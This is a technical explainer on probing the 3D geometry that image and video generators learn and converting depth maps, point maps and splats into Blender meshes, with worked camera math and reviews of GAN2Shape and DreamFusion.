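# Reading out the 3D geometry that image and video generators learn, and importing it into Blender

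## What it means to read out a generator's 3D geometry

Image generators are neural networks that produce pictures, usually from a written description, and video generators do the same for video. Developers train them on flat images and footage, but the results tend to look like photographs of solid places. For example, a generated picture of a living room might show a sofa against the far wall, a floor lamp half hidden behind the armrest and a rug whose sides converge with distance. A viewer can tell what stands in front of what and make a fair guess at the distance across the room.

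Blender, a free program for building and editing 3D scenes, can open the picture only as a flat image. To reconstruct the room in 3D, it needs information that the image file does not contain: how far each visible point is from the imaginary camera, the camera's focal length, which points belong to the same surface, and the shape of the back of the sofa, which the picture doesn't show.

One way to get the numbers is to have another system guess them. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison had ChatGPT Images 2.5 make a picture of a Fabergé egg themed after a television series, pasted it into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a Blender model. The agent, running GPT-6 Astra, built one in 17 minutes and 51 seconds. It had only the finished picture, so it could not use anything the image generator had computed but not drawn. Reading out a generator's geometry means looking for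 the missing numbers inside the generator itself. This more ambitious approach rests on the idea that the generator already holds some of them, in some form, because they helped it draw the scene.

### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the generators that researchers examine for 3D geometry are latent diffusion models, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. In the first of two training stages, developers train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array, the latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid with a few numbers in each cell. Rombach and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 32, looking for one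 that discards only detail people hardly notice.

The second stage trains the denoiser. The training program takes the latent of a real picture, mixes in random noise, and has the denoiser predict what the noise was. A number called the timestep, *t*, fixes how much noise goes in. Training minimises the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise that went in, z_t the noisy latent, τ(y) the text prompt after a text encoder has turned it into numbers, and ε_θ the denoiser's prediction. The formula has no term for depth, for a camera or for objects. If the denoiser acquires any 3D structure, it does so because the structure helps it to predict noise.

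To make a new picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise. At each of a few dozen to a thousand steps, the denoiser predicts the noise and the program removes some of it. The prompt enters at each step through cross-attention, which lets every location in the emerging picture draw on the words relevant to it. The decoder then converts the clean latent to pixels in one pass. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this family, the denoiser has about 860 million adjustable numbers and the text encoder 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Stable Diffusion's denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid and enlarges it again. Many newer models use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into small patches and passes them through a stack of similar blocks.

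Video generators work the same way but also compress time. The technical report *Wan* (2025) describes an open video generator whose VAE shrinks each side of the frame by a factor of 8 and the number of frames by a factor of about 4, with 16 numbers per cell. The first frame gets its own slice of the latent, and each later slice covers four frames. A clip of 81 frames at 1280 × 720 pixels thus becomes 21 slices, which the transformer processes as 75,600 patches. A method that reads camera positions from this latent has to handle up to four positions per slice.

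A researcher could try to read geometry at four places along this route. The finished pixels are the easiest to get, and the only one of the four that a closed commercial generator offers. The final latent comes just before them. The decoder produces the picture from this latent alone, so the latent must contain everything the picture shows. Reading from it saves a decoding step but shows no more of how the denoiser worked. The activations do show more of this, because they are the numbers that the denoiser's layers compute while it runs. They differ by layer and by timestep. *DiffusionBrowser* (2025), which presents a tool for previewing videos while a generator is still making them, reports that simple linear readouts can find scene properties in the activations early in the denoising, including depth and the direction each surface faces.

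The last place to look for geometry is the weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training. They don't contain any individual room. Researchers study them indirectly, by running many samples through the network and checking what holds across all of them, such as whether the same pattern of activations always occurs with the same camera angle.

### Depth maps, point maps, meshes and splats

A readout seldom produces something that Blender can edit straight away. The most common output is a depth map, an image whose value at each pixel is the distance from the camera to the visible surface. For the 512 × 512 living room, that makes 262,144 distances. These distances alone don't determine the room's shape, because they could describe a wider or narrower room depending on the focal length. Unprojection combines them with the camera parameters to get 3D points. A point map skips this step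 because it already stores a 3D position for every pixel. The positions share a coordinate frame, so points from several frames of a video can be placed in one space.

Both formats have one surface per pixel, the nearest one. The wall behind the sofa is missing, and so is the sofa's back.

A mesh is a surface made of connected triangles or polygons, and it is the form that Blender edits. Converting points to a mesh requires deciding which neighbouring points to join, and points that are neighbours in the picture can be far apart in space, like the edge of the armrest and the far wall. Gaussian splats avoid this decision by storing a scene as many soft, coloured ellipsoids that overlap and blend when rendered. The result can look very good from many angles and still have no definite surface to select, cut or measure. The more a depth map is processed into a tidy mesh, the more of the result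 may come from the conversion. For example, the back of an imported sofa may well have been added during conversion rather than by the generator.

### Shown, decodable and used geometry

So "the generator's geometry" can mean three things. *Shown geometry* is the 3D scene that the finished image or video is consistent with, if there is one. There may be none if, for example, the lamp's shadow and the sofa's shadow imply different lights in a scene that has only one. *Decodable geometry* is 3D structure that a trained readout, or probe, can predict from latents or activations. *Used geometry* is 3D structure inside the model that causally shapes what it generates. To establish use, a researcher needs an intervention, which means changing activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In the living room, the distance to the sofa is decodable if a probe predicts it correctly.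 It is used if increasing it inside the network makes the generator draw the sofa smaller and further back, with the rug and shadows to match. A recovered shape is *faithful* if it matches both the output and the used geometry.

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) trains linear readouts to recover the viewing direction from the activations of eight pretrained models, four of them image generators. The input images show a red and a blue ball on a chequered floor. As the camera moves round the balls, the renderer adjusts the camera's aim and focal length to keep their centres on exactly the same pixels. The positions of the balls in the image therefore don't reveal the viewing direction, which has to be inferred from perspective, shading and shadows.

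The readouts were accurate to within a few degrees, where guessing gives an error of 90°. But a small network that received only measurements of the balls and their shadows did equally well, so the readouts might have been using the same simple cues. On camera positions outside the range used for fitting, the measurement-based network was off by 63° on average, while the readout from PixArt-α, a text-to-image diffusion transformer, was off by only 6.5°. In PixArt-α, the difference between the activations at the two balls also moved around a single plane as the camera circled, and the plane was the same in every scene. At the sixth block, this plane accounted for 71% of the variation in held-out scenes.

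Ding then intervened on the plane. Erasing it at that block raised the error of a readout one block later from about 7° to 37°, so later layers get much of their information about direction through it. But when Ding regenerated test images while holding the plane at the value for a camera turned by 90° or 180°, the view in the picture moved by 7° at most. The edit instead changed the balls' material, the shadows and the texture of the ground. A second method left the activations alone and adjusted the noisy latent in whatever way brought the readout closer to the requested direction. The readout moved towards that direction, but the picture still showed the old view, with recoloured balls. Ding's explanation is that both edits concentrate on the balls, which cover 5% of the latent, whereas the floor, shadows and background have the most influence on the viewpoint.

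So the generator did not use the decodable viewpoint, at least not in any form that could steer the picture. Ding tried steering only on PixArt-α, and could judge it on only 8 of 16 images because the generator failed to reproduce the other 8 even without an edit. When scanned household objects replaced the balls, no model had a plane that held across scenes, and each pair of objects had its own.

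### A scene inside, or a patchwork

Two hypotheses could explain how a generator makes a convincing picture of a living room. On the scene hypothesis, the network forms something like a 3D scene from the prompt and then renders it. On the patchwork hypothesis, it combines many regularities of flat pictures: rugs narrow towards the top of the frame, lamps by sofas tend to be a certain height, and shadows in the same picture lean the same way. With enough of these regularities, the picture would look like a view of a room even though the network never represented the room in 3D.

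In one internet forum exchange, a participant asked whether the scene hypothesis was true. They thought it would be almost miraculous for a network to learn such a thing without anyone coding it. They found it more likely that the network used a collection of makeshift tricks, with results like a photograph pasted together from many others. The other participant defended the hypothesis by arguing from compression that a trained network is in effect a program of limited length that has to account for an enormous number of pictures. Rules for geometry take up far less space than a list of cases, so a program that has to be short will contain the rules, and training finds such a program. This participant conceded that concrete evidence was lacking, but said that many researchers hold this view.

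The weak step is the last one, that training finds the short program. It relies on a similarity between training and Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program able to produce the data and gives shorter ones more weight. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius sketches a way to derive this similarity, but says the derivation takes "a lot of hand waving". A comment on the alignment researcher John Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) raises another obstacle. Training improves a network in small steps, each of which has to help a little, so in practice it will never find a solution that works only once a thousand parts are in place. An internal scene is useless without something to render it, so the two might be hard to learn together. Or the network might learn them piecemeal, starting with a rough sense of near and far and adding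 shading later. The compression argument doesn't settle which of these happens, or how much geometry the short program would need. For a single picture, a rough depth for each region may be enough.

We also can't infer from a coherent picture that the network's internal representation is coherent. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each produce one image, such as a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search that evolved networks without a fixed target. The other learned to produce the same skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. The evolved network came close to having a single component for each feature of the skull, which could be varied by itself, while the conventionally trained one spread each feature over disconnected pieces that interfered with one another.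 These toy networks are counterexamples to the inference, though they are far simpler than a generator that can draw any room. The paper suggests that in an image generator with similarly tangled representations, neurons that change hair colour might also change the foliage in the background. Ding's edit, which was meant to turn the camera but altered the balls and the ground instead, looks a little like that.

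On the other hand, readouts that stay accurate for cameras well outside the range used to fit them are hard for a crude version of the patchwork hypothesis to explain, though they don't refute a better version. As Ding points out, image cues that vary with the angle in the same way in every scene would also produce a shared plane. The two hypotheses are also the ends of a range, and a network could fall between them, for example by representing depth reliably but not representing the camera at all.

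### Why interpretability researchers want the readout

Interpretability is the study of what the computations inside a neural network represent and do. A mesh in Blender would be useful to interpretability researchers mainly as a check on claims about what a network represents. They could measure a room in the mesh and see if a wall was wrong, whereas most such claims are labels on patterns of activations, which are hard to dispute.

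Wentworth has a more particular reason, which comes from his work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend. He thinks alignment depends on understanding which concepts any capable mind would form about the physical world. One way to find out, he says, is to train networks on images or video of physical systems, work out how each network represents those systems, and look for what the networks have in common. He has argued that the field is wrong to concentrate on language models, because text is already a high-level human description of the world. For example, a link inside an image generator between the human parts and the dog parts of a picture is fairly direct evidence of where dogs tend to be when people are around, whereas it is hard to work out what a statistical link between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model implies about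 actual people and dogs.

One of Wentworth's critics objected that text is better data to study than images. An image is a grid of colour values that records a 3D environment through a lens from one particular angle, which the critic considered very messy data, whereas text is already preprocessed into units close to the concepts people think with. Wentworth replied that this preprocessing is what needs explaining. Another critic doubted that the choice matters for now, since the field is still working on general questions, such as when networks become modular, whose answers should be much the same for any realistic kind of data. The dispute remains open for interpretability as a whole, but Wentworth has the stronger case for 3D structure. The effects of the lens and the angle, which the first critic counts as mess, are well-understood geometry, so researchers can use them to check a recovered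 scene against the picture.

Wentworth tried to put this into practice in late 2023 and early 2024, when he and his collaborator David Lorell spent three to four months building an image editor on top of a standard image generator. The editor was meant to work by changing "natural latents" inside the network. In their theory, a natural latent is a quantity that many separate parts of a system carry redundantly and that accounts for what those parts have in common. The energy of a gas is an example, since many small portions of the gas each give roughly the same value. If the network contained such variables, editing them should feel like changing things in the scene. They wanted to make edits such as moving one person's head and nothing else. They took the quickest and crudest option at every turn, to see whether the problem was easy. The editor did not work very well, and Wentworth later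 called the project a fairly major mistake, chiefly because they had learned so little from it. He judged it about as successful as an earlier trial on a tiny network for handwritten digits, where he had only wanted to move anything at all in a natural way.

The attempt could have failed because of the theory, the shortcuts or the network, and it had no way to show which, so it isn't evidence for the patchwork hypothesis. Editing through activations still has promise. The interpretability company Goodfire offers a canvas, described in *painting with concepts*, on which a user paints and drags features that the tool then writes into an image model's activations at the matching places. But the canvas is two-dimensional, so dragging a lamp across it sets where the lamp appears in the picture, not how far back in the room it stands.

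## Turning one depth map into a Blender mesh

A depth map supplies the distances that a flat image lacks. Suppose a probe has read one for the living-room picture from the generator's activations, or a separate network has estimated it from the pixels. The picture measures 512 × 512 pixels and the depths are in metres. Turning them into a mesh takes little more than school geometry. An engineer can fix the faults that come from careless conversion, but other faults arise because a single view doesn't contain all the necessary information.

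### From pixels to triangles

The usual model is a pinhole camera, an ideal camera in which all light passes through one point. Its focal length can be given in pixels. Say it is 500, with the image centre at (256, 256). A pixel in column u and row v, with depth Z, then has the position

X = (u − 256) Z / 500

Y = (v − 256) Z / 500

and Z itself is the third coordinate. Take a point on the lampshade at column 356, row 156 and a depth of 4 metres. It sits 100 columns to the right of the centre, so X is 100 × 4 / 500 = 0.8 metres. Y comes out at −0.8, which means 0.8 metres above the centre line, since rows count downwards.

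Z is the distance to a point measured along the camera's viewing direction. Some programs instead store the length of the ray from the camera to the point. At the corners of this picture, the ray is 1.23 times as long as Z, so confusing the two turns a flat wall facing the camera into a shallow bowl.

Each of the 262,144 pixels becomes a vertex of the mesh. Each square of four neighbouring pixels becomes two triangles, so the 511 × 511 squares give 522,242 triangles. The colours come from the picture.

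A popular shortcut skips the formula and uses the depth map to push the points of a flat grid forwards or backwards. The points move only in depth, so the sides of the rug converge in the mesh as they do in the picture. Unprojection also spreads the distant points apart, so the rug becomes a rectangle.

### Lens, axes and file formats

Blender gives focal lengths in millimetres, relative to an imaginary sensor that is 36 mm wide by default. The 512 columns span that width, so a focal length of 500 pixels becomes 36 × 500/512 ≈ 35.2 mm. With this focal length and a 512 × 512 render, the Blender camera renders each vertex at the pixel it came from.

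Nerfstudio's *Data conventions*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that reconstructs scenes from photographs, defines pixel coordinates as referring to pixel centres. If the picture runs from 0 to 512, the first pixel's centre is at 0.5. Leaving out the 0.5 shifts a point at a depth of 4 metres sideways by 4 mm, which hardly matters for one picture.

A mistake with the axes matters much more. *Camera Conventions*, the guide to the Python camera library camtools, describes the camera axes that computer-vision software commonly uses, with x pointing right, y pointing down and z pointing forward, away from the camera. In Blender, x also points right, but y points up and the camera looks along −z. The conversion therefore changes the signs of y and z, so the lampshade point (0.8, −0.8, 4) becomes (0.8, 0.8, −4). Together, these changes rotate the points half a turn about the x axis. Changing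 only one sign produces a mirror image of the room, with the lettering on the book spines reversed.

In Blender's world axes, z points up and y points forward. An unrotated camera looks straight down, so the far wall lies where the floor should be. Rotating the camera and the mesh together by 90° about the x axis stands the room upright and moves the lampshade point to (0.8, 4, 0.8). If the picture doesn't show the room from a level camera, the floor still slopes, and the user has to rotate the whole scene until the floor is level.

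Blender's importer can change the axes. The manual page *Stanford PLY*, which covers one common file type, describes settings for which axis of the file points forward and which points up. It gives −Z forward and Y up for files from programs that use Y as the up axis, as many do. By the same logic, unconverted computer-vision coordinates need Z forward and −Y up.

PLY suits this job because it can hold bare points, coloured points or triangles. According to Blender's *File Formats*, the program also handles glTF, OBJ, STL, FBX, Alembic and Universal Scene Description, but native support for the older COLLADA format ended with version 4.5 LTS. That version also added a Point Cloud object for scans and other large sets of unconnected points.

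Blender gained native support for Gaussian splats later. In June 2026, Rubloff's *Blender Opens Official Design Task for Native Gaussian Splat Import and Rendering* reported that Blender's head of development had begun planning it and that users had needed add-ons until then. Version 5.3 followed in November. Linuxiac's *Blender 5.3 Released with Gaussian Splatting, Vulkan by Default* reports that it imports splats from PLY and SPZ (a compressed format), stores them as point clouds and renders them with all three of Blender's engines. Root.cz's *Blender 5.3 používá Vulkan 1.1, přináší 3D Gaussian Splatting* also lists glTF, which had been only a stretch goal in June.

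In the design Rubloff describes, each splat is a point with a size, a rotation, an opacity and a set of colour coefficients. Blender can move and filter these points. A PLY file may therefore open as an editable mesh or as a cloud of points with no surface, depending on what it contains. According to Linux Adictos' *Blender 5.3*, the release can't yet export splats and allows only limited changes to the lighting after capture.

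Blender's Apply Transform command writes an object's rotation permanently into its data. Creative Bloq's *Blender 5.3 finally gets game-changing native Gaussian splat support*, written in September about the test version, reports that the command didn't yet update the rotations of the individual splats. When correcting the axes, it is therefore safer to rotate the object and leave the rotation unapplied.

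### Stretched surfaces and other conversion faults

The simple recipe joins every pixel to its neighbours, including neighbours across an object's outline. If the sofa's armrest is 2 metres from the camera and the wall behind it is 4 metres from the camera, neighbouring vertices on the armrest are about 4 mm apart, but a triangle that crosses the outline is 2 metres long. These triangles are almost edge-on from the original viewpoint, so they are hard to notice, but from the side they form a sheet of smeared colour from the armrest back to the wall.

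The standard repair is to delete triangles whose corners differ too much in depth, but the limit is awkward to choose. A limit of 5% removes the sheet behind the armrest but leaves a picture frame attached to a wall 3 cm behind it, because at 4 metres that gap is less than 1% of the depth. A limit of 0.7% would separate the frame from the wall, but with the camera 1.5 metres above the floor, it would also cut the floor into strips from about 5 metres onwards, because the depth of a floor seen at a shallow angle changes quickly from one row of pixels to the next. A converter does better if it also accounts for the slope of the surface, or uses a separate network to mark which pixels belong to which object.

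Saving or resizing a depth map can introduce faults that look like errors in the model's geometry. An ordinary 8-bit greyscale image has 256 levels, so a depth range of 8 metres is divided into steps of about 3 cm, and the floor turns into terraces. A 16-bit image reduces the steps to roughly a tenth of a millimetre. Enlarging a depth map with the smooth interpolation that suits photographs creates false depths at the edges of objects. Between the armrest at 2 metres and the wall at 4, it inserts pixels at 3 metres, which become points floating between the two.

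These are all engineering problems. A terraced floor or a sheet behind the sofa may come from how the file was made, so it makes sense to check that before blaming the generator.

### Scale, offset and focal length

Even a flawless conversion needs correct depth values, but many depth networks predict depth only up to an unknown scale a and offset b. The true depth is a × prediction + b. The two unknowns have very different effects, as the example of a single wall shows.

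Seen from above, the wall runs away from the camera at 45°. Three points on it, at (X, Z) = (−1.33, 2.67), (0, 4) and (4, 8), appear at columns 6, 256 and 506 of the picture. The table shows the result of unprojecting these three pixels after various errors. The slope is the change in Z divided by the change in X, first from the left point to the middle point, then from the middle point to the right point.

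| Error | Recovered points (X, Z) | Slopes | Recovered wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1.33, 2.67), (0, 4), (4, 8) | 1 and 1 | Flat, at 45° |
| Every depth doubled | (−2.67, 5.33), (0, 8), (8, 16) | 1 and 1 | Flat, at 45°, twice as large |
| 2 metres added to every depth | (−2.33, 4.67), (0, 6), (5, 10) | 0.57 and 0.80 | Bent by about 9° |
| Focal length of 1,000 instead of 500 | (−0.67, 2.67), (0, 4), (2, 8) | 2 and 2 | Flat, at 63° |
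| 0.125 added to every 1/Z | (−1, 2), (0, 2.67), (2, 4) | 0.67 and 0.67 | Flat, at 34° |

A wrong scale doesn't distort the shape, because X, Y and Z are all multiplied by the same factor. The user can measure a door in Blender and resize the room to suit. An offset distorts the shape because it changes near depths proportionally more than far ones. Adding 2 metres increases the nearest depth by 75% and the farthest by only 25%, so each point moves outwards along its ray by a different proportion and the wall bends.

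The last row applies to networks that predict inverse depth, 1/Z, with an unknown offset. Along a flat wall, inverse depth changes by equal steps across the picture (0.375, 0.25 and 0.125 at the three points). Adding a constant keeps the steps equal, so the wall comes out flat but at the wrong angle. Because not every offset bends a wall, someone diagnosing a warped room needs to know which quantity the network predicted.

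A wrong focal length changes the width and height of the scene but not its depth. Flat surfaces stay flat, but right angles can change. For example, if the user entered a focal length of 1,000 instead of the correct 500, two walls that meet at 90° in the far corner of the room, each at 45° to the camera's viewing direction, would meet at 53°.

These errors are invisible from the original camera position, because unprojection places each vertex on the ray through its own pixel. The textured mesh reproduces the picture from there however wrong the depths are, as long as the Blender lens matches the focal length (70.3 mm for the focal length of 1,000 pixels). To check the shape, the user has to move the camera to the side.

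Outside knowledge about the scene can determine the focal length. If the camera is level and the two walls of that corner meet at a right angle, their skirting boards point towards two vanishing points on the horizon. When these lie a and b pixels to either side of the image centre, the focal length is √(ab) pixels. Here both distances are 500, so the focal length is again 500. But the right angle is an assumption about rooms that can't be checked from the picture.

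A generated image has no true focal length, whereas a photograph's lens had one even if nobody recorded it. You can only estimate a focal length that makes the geometry in the image consistent, and different parts of the image may need different values.

*Learning Depth from Single Images with Deep Neural Network Embedding Focal Length* (2018) points out that the available depth datasets each had a fixed focal length, so a network trained on one of them did not have to distinguish a change of focal length from a change of distance. The paper makes new training pictures by unprojecting each existing picture into 3D points with its known depths, then projecting those points through a virtual lens with a different focal length. The network receives the focal length as an input along with the picture.

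### The bas-relief ambiguity

Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille proved in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity* (1997) that, under certain conditions, no number of pictures of an object under different lighting can remove the remaining doubt about its shape, even though shading depends on shape. The ambiguity is named after shallow sculptures that seem to have full depth when viewed from the front.

Let z = f(x, y) be the depth of each visible point. The proof concerns all the surfaces of the form

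z = λf(x, y) + μx + νy

where λ flattens or stretches the object in depth, and μ and ν tilt it by adding a slanting plane. It assumes a matte surface, light sources that are very far away, and parallel viewing rays, which is roughly what a very long lens gives. For every picture of the original object, there is then a light direction under which the transformed object produces an identical picture. The transformed object also needs different paint. A flattened one, for example, has to be darker where its surface turns away from the viewer.

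The proof is short. The brightness of a matte point is the dot product b·s, where s stands for the direction and strength of the light, and b is the surface's perpendicular direction multiplied by its albedo, the fraction of light it reflects. The transformation multiplies b by a matrix G. If the light changes from s to G⁻ᵀs at the same time, the two changes cancel:

(Gb)ᵀ(G⁻ᵀs) = bᵀGᵀG⁻ᵀs = bᵀs

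Shadows don't help either. A point faces away from the light when the product is negative, and the transformation doesn't change the product's sign. The transformation also keeps straight lines straight, so a light ray that grazes the nose and lands on the cheek still does, and the nose's shadow falls on the same part of the cheek.

Small movements don't reveal an object's true depth either. Belhumeur and colleagues rendered a flattened version of a scanned human head turned by 7°, a normal version turned by 5° and an elongated version turned by 3.5°, and the three looked nearly the same. When a head turns slightly, each point moves sideways in proportion to its depth times the angle of the turn, so a flatter head that turns further produces the same motion.

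A room seen through a 35 mm lens doesn't meet the condition of parallel rays. Under perspective, two pictures from different positions are enough in principle to determine the shape up to its overall size. But in a video clip where the camera hardly moves, small errors in the pictures cause large errors in the depth relief. A similar distortion appears in the table above, where the wrong focal length halved the wall's width but kept its depth. Apart from size, this gives the same shape as keeping the width and doubling the depth, as a relief with λ = 2 would.

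Resolving the ambiguity takes knowledge that isn't in the pictures. According to Belhumeur and colleagues, prior information about the albedo and the strength of the lights narrows the possibilities to the true surface and its reflection in depth, and cast shadows can then distinguish between the two.

### How depth networks supply the missing numbers

Modern depth networks learn in training how to infer geometry from a single image. *MoGe* (2024) presents one such network. A nearby camera with a wide lens and a distant camera with a long lens can take similar pictures, so the network predicts a point map whose overall scale and offset are unknown. A simple fit then recovers the offset in depth and the focal length. The network also outputs a mask over regions such as the sky, which have no definite depth and would otherwise become triangles in the mesh.

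The wall illustrates why the fit can work. Suppose the network predicts (−1.33, 0.67), (0, 2) and (4, 6), which is the right shape 2 metres too close. With t for the missing offset, the outer points have to land 250 pixels to the left and right of the centre, so

f × 1.33 / (0.67 + t) = 250

f × 4 / (6 + t) = 250

Only f = 500 and t = 2 satisfy both equations. A depth map alone wouldn't be enough to find these values, because the converter needs f before it can calculate X. The extra information comes from the network's prediction of the wall's shape. If the network had predicted a bent wall, the fit would have returned a different camera.

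*MoGe-2* (2025) keeps this arrangement and adds a separate output that estimates real-world scale from a summary of the whole image. This estimate depends on recognizing familiar objects, much as a person judges a room's size by its chairs, so a generated picture of a doll's house could easily come out as a full-sized home.

*Robust Geometry-Preserving Depth Estimation Using Differentiable Rendering* (2023) chooses the focal length by trial. It rebuilds the scene with several candidate values, renders each version from a new viewpoint and checks whether the results agree. Comparing depths identified suitable values more reliably than comparing images. The paper also describes LeReS, an earlier method that first assumes a field of view of 60°, then uses a second network to correct the offset and focal length from the distorted points. The living-room picture has a true field of view of 54°,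 so using 60° without correction would put the wall at about 42° instead of 45°.

When comparing such methods, it's important to check whether each one was given the camera intrinsics or had to estimate them. *CoL3D* (2025) presents a network that estimates the intrinsics together with the depth. In its point-cloud comparison on NYU, a standard set of indoor scenes, the competing methods received the intrinsics as extra input. Scores obtained with supplied intrinsics don't carry over to generated pictures, whose intrinsics are unknown.

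### Holes and missing backs

The mesh still has only the nearest surface at each pixel, so deleting the false sheet behind the sofa leaves a hole where the wall should be. The hole is larger than the sofa. For example, a sofa 2 metres wide and 3 metres from the camera hides a strip 3 metres wide on a wall 4.5 metres from the camera.

Conversion can't recover the hidden part of the wall, but it can often fill it plausibly by extending the flat surface on either side. The back of the sofa is harder because nothing visible continues into it. *Inferring Point Clouds from Single Monocular Images by Depth Intermediation* (2018) handles this with two networks. One predicts a depth map for the visible side of an object, and the other infers a complete set of points. A training term keeps the full shape aligned with the depth map, so the visible side limits what the second network can produce, while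 the back depends on the objects in its training data. The method worked on single objects, and the paper left whole scenes to future work.

Another option is to get a picture of the sofa from behind. If the sofa was generated, that picture has to come from the generator too, and it helps only if it shows the same sofa.

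## Fitting a 3D shape to an image generator: GAN2Shape and DreamFusion

To get more views of a generated sofa, a program can start with a crude 3D sofa, render it from a new angle, use the generator to correct the rendering, and then change the 3D shape to match the correction. After enough rounds, the renderings look like pictures the generator could have made. GAN2Shape (2020) and DreamFusion (2022) both work this way. Neither uses the generator's activations or needs a collection of 3D shapes to learn from. Researchers have since moved on from both methods, but both are good cases for examining how much of a recovered shape comes from the generator.

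### GAN2Shape step by step

*Do 2D GANs Know 3D Shape?* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2020) introduced GAN2Shape, a method that uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN trains two networks together. The generator turns a random vector into a picture in a single pass. The discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator misclassifies. The paper mainly used StyleGAN2, whose generator first converts the random vector into an intermediate vector *w* of 512 numbers, then draws the picture from *w*. Earlier work had found that changing *w* in certain directions turns a generated face to the side. GAN2Shape looks for such changes without human labels.

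For a picture of a face, the program starts with the depth map of an ellipsoid, which a separate segmentation network helps to line up with the face. It assumes that the camera and the light are directly in front, and fits the surface's albedo so that the rendered ellipsoid reproduces the picture.

Next, the program renders the ellipsoid from random viewpoints and under random lights. These renderings look like a photograph wrapped around an egg, but they show roughly how the features should move when the head turns. For each rendering, an encoder network predicts a change to *w* that makes the GAN generate a similar image. This projects the rendering onto the set of images the GAN can make. Because the GAN has learned to generate natural faces, its version tends to preserve the turn without the distortion.

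The program then treats the corrected pictures as photographs of one face and refits the shape. It minimises

Σᵢ distance(pictureᵢ, render(depth, albedo, viewᵢ, lightᵢ)) + λ · roughness(depth)

All the pictures share one depth map and one albedo, but each has its own viewpoint and light. The program re-estimates the viewpoints because the GAN may not have turned the face by exactly the angle in the rendering. The refitted shape then replaces the ellipsoid and the cycle repeats, usually for four rounds. For a single car or church, the program makes 3,200 such renderings.

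### How accurate the shapes were

GAN2Shape produced convincing shapes for human faces, cats, cars and buildings. For horses, it recovered only the rough shape of the head and belly, because an ellipsoid is a poor guide to how a horse looks from another angle. The mesh comes from a depth map, so it has no back. The method assumes a camera with a field of view of about 10°, so a user would need a lens of about 206 mm to unproject the depth map for Blender.

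Pan and colleagues measured the error on synthetic faces with known depth. The table gives results for 500 test images. The depth error ignores overall scale, and the angle error is the average angle between the predicted and true directions that the surface faces. Unsup3d is an earlier method that learns shape from 2D images without a GAN.

| Method | Depth error (×10⁻²) | Angle error |
|---|---|---|
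| Network trained on true depth | 0.419 | 10.8° |
| GAN2Shape | 0.756 | 14.8° |
| Unsup3d | 0.807 | 16.3° |
| GAN2Shape, flat starting shape | 1.021 | 20.5° |
| GAN2Shape, no symmetry assumption | 1.023 | 17.1° |
| Unsup3d, no symmetry assumption | 1.334 | 33.8° |
| Average of the true depth maps | 1.978 | 23.0° |
| Constant depth | 2.723 | 43.2° |

GAN2Shape clearly does better than using an average face for everyone, but its lead over Unsup3d is small, and both headline figures rely on assuming that faces are symmetrical. Dropping that assumption raises GAN2Shape's depth error by about a third, as does starting from a flat shape. Other changes to the starting shape, such as halving the ellipsoid's height or moving it sideways by a quarter of the image width, hardly matter.

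In *Replicating and Improving GAN2Shape Through Novel Shape Priors and Training Steps*, Galatolo and Nilsson (2022) rebuilt GAN2Shape and reproduced its results with "varying degrees of success" on subsets of the cat, car and celebrity-face pictures. New starting shapes helped in some cases where the ellipsoid was unsuitable, so the choice of starting shape can matter more than the face results suggest.

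A follow-up, *2D GANs Meet Unsupervised Single-view 3D Reconstruction*, addressed the missing back. It uses a StyleGAN to generate views from all around an object and trains a network on them to reconstruct the object from one picture.

### DreamFusion and score distillation

A StyleGAN2 model usually generates only one kind of object. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model, so a user can ask for any object with a text prompt and no starting picture.

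DreamFusion stores the object as a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that takes a position and returns a colour and a density, which measures how opaque that point is. To render a pixel, the program samples points along a ray and blends their colours, with dense points hiding whatever lies behind them. Every step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how each of the NeRF's parameters affects each pixel.

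At every iteration, the program picks a random camera and light, renders a 64 × 64 picture and adds noise to it. Imagen's denoiser predicts the noise, and the program uses the prediction to adjust the NeRF. One object takes 15,000 iterations, or about an hour and a half on four of Google's TPU chips.

The adjustment follows a rule that Poole and colleagues call score distillation sampling. Write x for the rendering and θ for the NeRF's parameters. The noisy picture is

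z_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

where ε is the added noise, and α_t and σ_t set the mixture at timestep t. The program uses the same error as the denoiser's training, ‖ε̂ − ε‖² with ε̂ as the predicted noise, but it keeps the denoiser fixed and changes the 3D object instead. By the chain rule, the gradient of the error with respect to θ has three factors:

(ε̂ − ε) × ∂ε̂/∂z_t × ∂x/∂θ

The middle factor is expensive to compute and unreliable at low noise. Leaving it out gives the score distillation gradient:

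∇_θ L = E_{t,ε}[ w(t) (ε̂ − ε) ∂x/∂θ ]

The E stands for an average over random timesteps and noise, and w(t) weights the timesteps.

A short calculation explains why this works. The predicted noise implies a clean picture, x̂ = (z_t − σ_t ε̂)/α_t. Substituting for z_t gives

x̂ − x = (σ_t/α_t)(ε − ε̂)

The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it pushes the rendering towards the clean picture that the denoiser's prediction implies. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.4 has a noisy value of 0.62 when α_t = 0.8, σ_t = 0.6 and ε = 0.5. If the denoiser predicts noise of 0.3, the implied clean value is 0.55, so the pixel should become brighter.

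The factor ∂x/∂θ translates this correction into a change to the object. The pixel gets brighter if the surface becomes paler or turns towards the light. One view isn't enough to determine which change is right, but the next view shows the same NeRF from a different camera position. Over thousands of views, the object settles into a shape whose renderings need little correction from any side.

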